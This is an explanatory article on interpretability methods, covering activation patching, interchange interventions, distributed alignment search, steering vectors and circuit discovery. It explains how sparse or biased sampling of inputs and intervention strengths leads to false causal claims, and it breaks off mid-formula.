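# Choosing interventions on a neural network's activations so that causal claims hold across its inputs

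## What an intervention on activations tests

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of simple calculations, each using the results of the one before. In a large language model, the input is a text prompt, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The model has layers, often a few dozen, and at each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain in which the activation at layer 0 is the input, the activation at each later layer is a function of the activation at the layer below, and the last activation is the output.

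Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every number in its computation. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network but still lack an explanation that a person can use. Researchers want a shorter description, such as "the network stores the sum of the first two numbers here" or "this direction makes the model more generous".

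Such descriptions are causal claims, and researchers test them by changing the supposed cause and watching the effect. In a causal model, a mechanism computes each variable from other variables. The simplest intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the downstream mechanisms unchanged. This method suits networks far better than weather or economies, because a researcher can set any activation to any exact value and rerun the same input as often as needed.

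### Activation patching

Activation patching, the most familiar intervention, copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the output. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer is now "Paris", the overwritten activation matters for naming the city. The input whose run the researcher alters, here the Colosseum prompt, is called the base input, and the input that supplies the saved activation is called the source input.

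Often the answer shifts without flipping, so a graded measure is more useful than a yes or no. A common one is the logit difference (LD), the network's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 0 after the patch. The effect is then 0.5, because patching this one activation closed half the gap between the two prompts.

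The choice of base prompt also affects what the result means. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

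### Interchange interventions

A successful patch shows that a location in the network affects the output, but not what information that location holds. To test what it holds, a researcher needs an explanation specific enough to predict the result of each patch. A patch that tests such a prediction is called an interchange intervention.

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in one hidden state, and then adds the third. Suppose the base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6]. If the explanation is right, the hidden state stores 4 in the base run and 9 in the source run, so copying it from the source run into the base run should produce 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input produces on its own. An output of 14 is evidence for the explanation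 but not conclusive, because a network that stored the sum in that state only when it was below ten would also pass this test.

The natural next step is to run many swaps and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps whose outcome the explanation predicts correctly. For swaps with a single source, the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give comes to

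$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{b \leftarrow s} = H_{b \leftarrow s}\right]$$

where X is the set of inputs, N is the network's output on base input b after a swap from source input s, H is the output that the explanation predicts for the same swap, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise.

This version weights all pairs equally. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define IIA more generally, as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions, and the choice of distribution can greatly change the score. If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy, so a network could score 100% however it computes its answers.

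IIA is one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation predicts what the network does under interventions. In the strict theory, an explanation must hold under every intervention it covers. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers use graded measures. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list what a researcher must choose before measuring faithfulness: how to compare the two outputs, which interventions to count and how heavily to weight them, and how to summarise the results. The same swaps can produce a high average score and a very low worst-case score.

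### Swapping a subspace instead of neurons

The adding example assumed that one hidden state holds one quantity. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how that assumption fails, using a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical AND (1 is true, 0 is false). Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive, which is correct for all four input combinations.

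When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), an explanation with one variable per input predicts that swapping the first variable gives "true", since both inputs then count as 1. Swapping the first neuron moves it from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94. The total is then −0.26, so the network answers "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the total is 0.08 and the answer is "true". The explanation was correct, but the first test failed because the rotation mixes the two variables across both neurons.

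Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such axes automatically. It learns a rotation R of the activation so that a chosen block of rotated coordinates, a subspace of the original space, can stand in for a variable in the explanation. The swap then builds a new activation from the base activation and the source activation:

$$a_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,a_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,a_{\text{source}}\right)$$

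Here P₁ keeps the coordinates under test and P₀ keeps all the others. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's outputs after these swaps match the explanation's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen.

On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment nearest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also found that DAS could raise IIA on untrained, random networks when the hidden layer was very large compared with the input. A search over many possible alignments finds some agreement by chance, so a high IIA is stronger evidence when it is measured on swaps that weren't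 used in the search.

### Steering

Steering adds to an activation instead of overwriting part of it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes this as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation, v is a direction and α is the steering strength. The direction is usually a difference of means, which is the average activation over prompts that express a concept minus the average over prompts that do not.

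In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts to steer a model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations while it continued the text "I hate you because". Steering changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

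In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured how an intervention changed a numerical output. They prompted the language model Qwen 2.5-7B to play the Dictator Game, in which it receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another player who has no say. They added an "altruism" direction at layer 20 and recorded the gift, which averaged 15 dollars at strength 0 and reached 55 dollars at strength 3.

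The coefficient of 3 is meaningful only at this layer of this model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that the typical size of an activation changes with depth and architecture, so the same coefficient can make a small relative change in one place and a large one in another. Its remedy is to report both the coefficient and the size of the added vector relative to the typical activation at that layer.

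Steering also supports a different kind of claim than an interchange intervention does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but that the reverse does not hold. Steering can push an activation to values that no ordinary input produces, and it can work through a component that the network never uses to distinguish inputs. A researcher may therefore steer a network successfully without learning how it reasons.

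### What a study samples

Patching and steering can both be described by a function r(x, z), the output measure when the network runs on input x under an intervention of value z. In patching, z is the inserted activation. In steering, z is the strength α, and r(x, 0) is the behaviour of the untouched network. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, x is the Dictator Game prompt, z is 3, and r(x, 3) is 55 dollars, so the effect of steering is r(x, 3) − r(x, 0), or 40 dollars. Each r is defined for a fixed layer, token position, and direction or subspace, and changing any of these gives a new r to measure.

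Every study therefore samples base inputs, source inputs or values, and places in the network, even if it doesn't call them samples. Two more experiments illustrate the range. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited verb bias inside steering vectors. Verb bias is the degree to which a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with directions for emotions while it chose between activities. They scored its preferences as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players from game results. Steering with "blissful" raised the rating of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303.

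| Study | Base inputs | Sources or values | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda, factual recall | 145 pairs of prompts | Activations from the matching prompt | Groups of five adjacent layers, at the subject's last token |
| Zhou and colleagues | 250 sentence pairs for each of 22 verbs | Verb bias left alone, mirrored, or set to either extreme | 6 of 40 layers, at the verb |
| Sun and Zhang, altruism | 6 games | Strengths from −5 to 5 | Layer 20 of 28 |
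| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | 64 activities, compared in pairs | 35 emotion directions, all at half the average activation size | Middle layers |

These choices are reasonable, but they affect the findings. Zhou and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from studying every layer. In their study, steering vectors from layer 10 did not reliably push the model towards the intended sentence structure, while vectors from layer 15 onward did so for every verb. If they had tested only the first two layers on their list, 5 and 10, they would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

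The choice of base input can matter as much. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda made the base run either by swapping in a related landmark or by scrambling the subject with random noise. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with the related landmark.

### Why continuous variables are harder

Sampling is unnecessary when a problem is small enough to test every case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through the equal-pairs task with three shapes and four slots, which allows 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The explanation has two true-or-false intermediate variables. There are 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 of a base and two sources. They built a network by hand to follow the explanation and checked by program that the two agreed on all of these combinations, which leaves no case untested for that network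 and those shapes.

Researchers can't test an intervention on every real prompt, because nobody can list every sentence. They can test both values of a yes-or-no variable on every prompt in a sample, but a continuous variable has infinitely many untested strengths between any two tested ones, and a finer grid shrinks these gaps without closing them. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of directions. Ten strengths along each of five directions make 100,000 combinations for a single prompt.

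Sun and Zhang's results show how testing too few intervention strengths can hide a reversal. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away less as the strength of an intervention meant to control altruism fell from 3 to −2, but it gave more again as the strength fell below −2. A study that tested only −2, 0 and 3 would have reported that giving rises steadily with strength, which is false below −2.

Zhou and colleagues observe that earlier causal interventions had largely targeted discrete features. They intervened on verb bias, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the steering vector, then made the smallest edit that would bring the prediction to a chosen target. When they replaced each verb's bias b with 1 − b, the slope of the relation between bias and the model's later choice of structure reversed. When they set every verb to the same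 extreme, the slope became nearly flat. This is better evidence than a single on-off comparison because the relation changed as predicted across a range of bias values. The test was still limited, since the only targets were one mirrored value per verb and the two ends of the scale.

Inputs can also vary continuously. In one prompt about taking Tylenol, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in milligrams from safe to dangerous. A researcher cannot find the right strengths on one prompt and reuse them on the rest. In a simplified model of a language model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that the strength at which it peaks depends on the context. The gaps are therefore in combinations of x and z.

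Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims an intervention supports. Suppose a researcher sets an activation to a new value and the model's rate of refusing harmful requests changes. That result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it would do so for a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. People usually want to make the broader, useful claim that "this direction controls that behaviour", even for inputs and values nobody has tried, so they need to know what to test before making it.

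## How sparse or biased sampling produces false claims

A researcher who tests only some combinations of input and inserted value can make a false claim about all of them in three ways. There may be too few tests to include the combinations where the claim fails. There may be many tests, but mostly in one part of the space, for example because every prompt follows the same pattern. Or the tests may cover the space well, but the researcher reports only the average effect, which can be correct even when the intervention has opposite effects on different inputs. Running more tests of the same kind fixes the first problem but not the other two.

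### A network that fails in one corner

In a made-up network, a researcher can insert any value u from 0 to 1 at a certain place, and every input has a feature c, such as how formal the prompt is, that also runs from 0 to 1. According to the proposed explanation, the output will equal u whatever c is. This holds except when u exceeds 0.8 and c exceeds 0.75. The possible combinations of u and c form a square, and the explanation fails in one corner that covers 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of it.

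If the researcher draws u and c uniformly at random, each test has a 95% chance of missing the corner. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tests miss}) = 0.95^{\,n}$$

With 20 tests this chance is 36%, so the explanation would score 100% in more than a third of such studies. The chance drops below 5% only from 59 tests, and it is 0.6% at 100. If the failure covered only 1% of the square, the researcher would need 299 tests to bring the chance below 5%. Evenly spaced tests could find the corner with fewer runs, and a confidence interval would show that 20 passes out of 20 are compatible with a sizeable failure rate, but neither helps if the prompts never produce high values of c.

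Suppose every prompt in the study has c below 0.75. The explanation then gets a perfect score whether the study runs 20 tests or 20,000. No statistic computed from these tests can reveal the failure, because it never occurs in them.

Reusing prompts causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a researcher chooses five prompts at random and tries 20 random values of u on each, for 100 tests. If all five prompts have c below 0.75, which happens 24% of the time, every test will pass. With a fresh prompt for each test, the chance of every test passing was 0.6%. When a failure depends on the input, 100 runs on five prompts are much weaker evidence than 100 runs on 100 prompts.

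Averages can mislead even when the tests are many and well spread. Suppose that inside the corner the output falls by 0.1 whenever u rises by 0.1. For values of u above 0.8, raising u by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.1 on three quarters of inputs and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest. The average effect is 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. Raising u does raise the output on average, and more tests will estimate that average more precisely, but predictions based on it will have the wrong direction for a quarter of inputs.

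### Circuits that change with the sample

The best evidence on how much sampling matters in real networks comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a network that supposedly does most of the work on some task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a statistical estimate that depends on the sample of inputs. The score of a connection, or edge, on one input is an ordinary patching effect:

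$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here x is the base input, x′ is the source input (an altered version of the same prompt), M is the value that edge e carries, and Y is the output measure. Researchers average S over a dataset and keep the edges with the largest averages.

Méloux and colleagues first computed S exactly for each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an older language model, on two tasks. In indirect object identification, the model should complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In greater-than, it should complete a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. Because the calculation was exact, this spread is a property of the network rather than a result of the measuring method.

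A standard deviation of half the mean shouldn't ruin an average on its own, since with 100 inputs the standard error would be only 5% of the mean. But exact scores require two runs of the network per edge per input, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, and with one common estimator, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A selection rule then uses the average scores to choose which edges belong to the circuit, and a small change in an average can drop an edge that was close to the cutoff.

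To measure the combined effect, Méloux and colleagues made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement (the bootstrap). They reran the whole search on each version using EAP-IG, a refined gradient estimator. They did this for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and added a third task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. They also tried new datasets from the same generators and, for two tasks, paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

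| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
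| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The mean overlap under the bootstrap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges each with that overlap would share about 14 edges. The mean is this high partly because one circuit, which has only one edge, has an overlap of 1.00. The other seven rows average 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the one-edge circuit reaches it under the bootstrap.

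The instability of the Llama circuits for indirect objects and verb agreement may not matter much, because these circuits were poor to begin with, giving a different answer from the full network on 66% to 80% of inputs. But the Llama circuits for greater-than disagreed with the full network on only 21% of inputs and still had the lowest or nearly the lowest overlap for their model.

On the five rows with all three figures, average overlap was 0.43 under the bootstrap, 0.75 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so the first two numbers should be close. The gap suggests that the bootstrap exaggerates how much a circuit would change in a replication, though the generated datasets may also differ from the originals in size or variety. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges vary with the sample but the general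 mechanism is somewhat more robust.

Faithfulness scores didn't show which circuit was right either. On the greater-than task with Llama Instruct, the researchers held the data fixed and ran the search with seven different settings. Six of the resulting circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, but they ranged from 10 to 28 edges, and two of them had an overlap below 0.1 with the reference circuit.

Better methods remove part of the instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a search designed to return the same circuit after limited edits to the dataset. In 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 image classes, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. However, the test used image networks and changed only the seed, so it doesn't establish that a differently chosen set of images would give the same circuit.

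Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improve the gradient estimator instead. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the original one in K small steps, then gives the gradient at each step equal weight. An activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next, so their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved:

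$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

where a is the activation and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. Equal weights can put edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which a branch that changes the output by 2/3 outscores a branch that changes it by 1. They then drew four samples of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 for each task and compared the circuits, using four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. CEAP circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, although they weren't consistently more faithful. Some of the apparent instability was therefore estimation error.

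### Prompts bunched in one format

Rewording prompts is a harder problem than resampling them. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks for the nouns and verbs. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. In the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M, circuits also depended on the template.

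*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which traces the causes of each attention decision from a single run without patching. On indirect object identification, GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the two names, while Pythia-160M's were sensitive to smaller changes in wording. A study in which every prompt names the two people in the same order could describe one of GPT-2's mechanisms accurately but wrongly present it as the only mechanism for the task. The same error arises when the made-up network is tested only on prompts with c below 0.75.

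This result and the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrases can both hold, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits after averaging over a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. An average over a mixture of formats can be steady even if few individual prompts use the averaged circuit. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement, the task where the split in GPT-2 small was clear.

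A circuit found on one prompt format can favour the wrong output on another. Wu and colleagues took two verb-agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", and ran each through the circuit they had found on the other. They measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. On the senators prompt, this difference fell from 0.353 in the full network to 0.257. On the teachers prompt, it fell from 0.120 to −0.224, so the circuit favoured the wrong verb forms, whereas the circuit found on that prompt gave 0.072. This single pair of prompts shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

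Setting most of a network's weights to zero during training produces smaller circuits, but on a task about closing quotation marks in code, the circuits were no more similar across templates. The average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse network and 0.37 in an ordinary network with similar test performance.

A sample can also be biased by covering too few answer formats. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the same literal label. Researchers who test only the original labels cannot distinguish a vector that promotes a particular word from one that promotes the correct answer.

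### Whether variation between inputs is harmless

A circuit with a good average score can still match the full network very badly on individual inputs. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is "largely benign", because most of the extreme scores come from the way researchers calculate them. The usual score is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|$$

where Q is the change in the output measure when the altered prompt is replaced by the original, so 0 is a perfect match. Suppose Q is 0.01 for the full network and 0.11 for the circuit. Then U is 10, which looks disastrous. If the values are 0.50 and 0.60, U is only 0.2, although the circuit is off by 0.10 in both cases.

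The data largely support this account. In one verb-agreement template, a single prompt scored around 20 while most scored low, even though each prompt had its own circuit. Across prompts, U tended to be highest where the full network's response was weakest, while the plain gap between circuit and network tended to be larger where the response was strong. Wu and colleagues explain that weak responses are harder to capture because, as a response grows, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor edges only a little more. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of a weak response.

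This argument doesn't account for the variation that Méloux and colleagues found. Their S is a difference that isn't divided by the response on each input, so a weak response can't inflate it. Its spread, which is half the mean, reflects real differences in what an edge does. The reversal on the teachers prompt was also measured as a plain difference in probabilities.

How much the spread matters depends on the claim. If an edge's effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, the effect would have the opposite sign from the mean on about 2% of inputs. It would be reasonable to say that the edge helps with the task, but any claim about how much it helps on a given prompt would be unreliable. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, the effect would appear to reverse on about 16% of inputs, though many of those reversals could be noise if the effects were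 estimated with gradients.

Wu and colleagues recommend a score that adds up the responses over all inputs before dividing. This keeps a few weak responses from dominating the result, but it also lets errors cancel. A circuit that overshoots by 0.2 on half the inputs and undershoots by 0.2 on the rest would get a perfect score. Researchers who adopt this score should also report the size of the gap on individual inputs.

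### One steering vector with opposite effects

Reversals are much more common in steering than a spread of half the mean would produce. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards 36 behaviours, each with its own dataset of two-choice questions. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, measuring how much steering changed the logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all seven moved the model towards the behaviours on average, but steering moved it away on about a third of the test inputs. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

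A larger training set wouldn't have fixed these reversals. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples differed widely from one draw to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). The reversals occurred with 250 examples, enough for the direction to have settled. They were more common for behaviours whose training examples pointed in conflicting directions. Braun (2026) concludes in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

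Small training sets also cause errors, because the results depend on which examples are drawn. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on Gemma-2-2B with 24 labelled examples per concept, redrawing the training examples five times. Spherical Steering improved the overall score by 0.0009 on average, but the typical standard deviation between draws for a single concept was 0.0434, so someone with only one draw could easily report a gain or a loss. LoReFT, which trains an edit to a subspace of the activation, improved the score by 0.534 with a standard deviation of 0.124, so it clearly helped, though the exact size of the gain was uncertain.

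Inputs can also fail to respond at all. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. A strength of 8 moved almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

An intervention can affect inputs fairly evenly. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) tested steering on how language models interpret words such as "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all". Steering at a fixed strength increased such readings in all four models, fairly evenly across test items. An average describes that result well, but a researcher can only know this after looking at the individual items.

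An average can also reveal a reversal that doesn't show up in other evidence. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors that reliably distinguish text with a concept from text without it. In Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, adding some of these vectors suppressed the concept on average. This problem is different from the one Braun and colleagues found, and easier to fix, because the researcher can flip the vector's sign. Sign corrections of this kind improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, though neither sign helps when a vector works on half the inputs and backfires on the rest.

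In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety, using a difference-of-means vector (correct answers minus wrong ones). Steering favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, so the same vector favoured the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. This reversal appeared in both datasets they tested, but they steered only one model.

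The choice of training questions had an equally large effect. Yu and colleagues built one vector from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another from questions where it preferred the wrong one. Both were averages of correct minus wrong over 80 pairs, yet in a two-dimensional projection they pointed in nearly opposite directions. A "correctness" vector built and tested on questions the model mostly gets right could therefore work on those questions but worsen the model's answers on the ones it gets wrong. Splitting the test questions by the model's initial preference would expose the problem.

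## Stating exactly what the claim covers

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, "this direction carries correctness" was true for some questions and false for others, and the wording gives no hint of which. To turn such a sentence into something that tests can confirm or refute, a researcher has to specify a population of inputs, an intervention distribution (the rule for which interventions count and how heavily), a score for each test, and a standard that the scores must meet. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, combines the population, the distribution and the score into an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate:

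$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim \Pi}\big[\,Y(x, i)\,\big]$$

Here D is the population of inputs, Π is the intervention distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for running the network on input x under intervention i.

For the network that adds three numbers, the claim that one hidden state carries the sum of the first two could be made testable as follows. The base and source inputs are triples of whole numbers from 0 to 9, all equally likely. The test copies the hidden state from the source run into the base run, and scores 1 if the output is the sum of the source's first two numbers and the base's third, and 0 otherwise. The claim passes if the average score is at least 0.95. A network that stores the sum there only when it is below ten fails this test, because 45% of the sums are ten or more. If the numbers run only from 0 to 4, no sum exceeds 8 and the same network gets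 a perfect score.

The score needs to be defined as carefully as the population. For activation patching, Asiaee uses the patching effect, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Clipping stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also hides reversals. If a patch fully restores the behaviour on half the inputs and pushes it equally far the wrong way on the other half, the mean effect is 0 but the clipped mean is 0.5.

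Statisticians who run simulations have made this kind of mistake too. *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (Stokes, Shrier and Steele, 2023) re-examines a textbook experiment on how well a small neural network learns a simple function and a complicated one. The textbook attributed the difference in performance to complexity, but the simple function had 2 input variables and the complicated one had 10. Keeping the signal-to-noise ratio equal also required noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 for the simple function and 0.0000029 for the complicated one. Because the score divided the prediction error by the noise variance, the tiny noise could produce much of the gap by itself. Stokes and colleagues repeated the experiment 5,000 times, but repetition could not separate these causes. They recommend defining the estimand before choosing where to place the tests. A patching study has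 the same defect if its source prompts differ from the base prompts in name, length and topic at once.

### Agreement under every matching intervention

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, starts from the strictest possible standard. Let L be the network and H the proposed explanation. The explanation is exact if, for every intervention I that it covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

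Solve gives the values of all the variables under an intervention, τ translates the network's state into the explanation's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the explanation. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the explanation under it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many definitions in the literature are versions of this rule, and report that the field has no consensus on which version suits which situation.

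A constructive abstraction is a special case of this rule, where each variable of the explanation has its own, non-overlapping group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which one neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. The two neurons' values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the translation is "same" when they are equal and "different" otherwise. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) put the pair into two different states that both mean "different", so an exact abstraction requires the rest of the network to treat those states alike. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that concepts are more typically spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Rotating the activation, as in the AND example, can then give new coordinates that do fall into separate groups.

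The approximate version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define puts the three choices behind a faithfulness score into one formula:

$$\mathbb{S}_{I \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

Sim measures how far apart the two results are, P is the intervention distribution, and 𝕊 is a summary statistic, usually the mean. An earlier definition takes the maximum error instead, so it needs no distribution.

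One of their examples shows how much it matters how the error is summarized across inputs. The low-level model adds whole numbers, while the explanation uses only tens. For 12 + 13, the explanation rounds both numbers down to 10 and predicts 20, which matches the true sum, 25, rounded down. For 17 + 15, it again predicts 20, but the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. If all last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10, even though the explanation is exact whenever the last digits add up to less than ten.

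In practice, "every intervention" covers only interventions that set activations to values some input produces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues determine what an activation stands for by running the network on an input and looking up the value that the explanation's variable takes on the same input. This gives no meaning to an activation that no input produces, so the explanation makes no prediction about it. This restricted form of abstraction is called interchange abstraction. If a hidden state holds sums from 0 to 18, forcing it to 500 does not test the explanation, and a perfect interchange score is no evidence about steering that pushes activations outside their usual range. The look-up fails if two inputs produce the same activation but the explanation assigns them different values, and the abstraction then does not hold for that choice of neurons.

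### Average, worst-case and regional claims

As before, r(x, z) is the output measure on input x under an intervention of value z. Let h(x, z) be the explanation's prediction of r(x, z), so the error is e(x, z) = |r(x, z) − h(x, z)|. A researcher can make three different claims about this error.

| Claim | Condition | What the tests must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of e is at most ε under D and Π | Random draws from D and Π, or draws with known weights |
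| Worst-case | e is at most ε for every x and z | Every case, or dense coverage plus a limit on how fast e can change |
| Regional | e is at most ε for every x and z in a named region | The same, but only inside the region, plus a way to tell whether a new case belongs to it |

The average claim is the easiest to test. For a bounded score, the number of random tests needed depends on the precision the researcher wants, not on the size of the network. But an average claim can hold even when failures are concentrated. The made-up network that fails in one corner meets a standard of 95% correct on average, although the explanation is wrong for every input and intervention in that corner. An average claim also holds only for D, so it no longer applies when the inputs change.

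No finite set of tests can establish a worst-case claim about a continuous variable without a further assumption. Suppose a researcher steers one prompt at the eleven whole-number strengths from −5 to 5 and finds that the explanation is right each time. Now add a narrow spike to the response:

$$r'(z) = r(z) + B\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|z - 2.5|}{0.4}\right)$$

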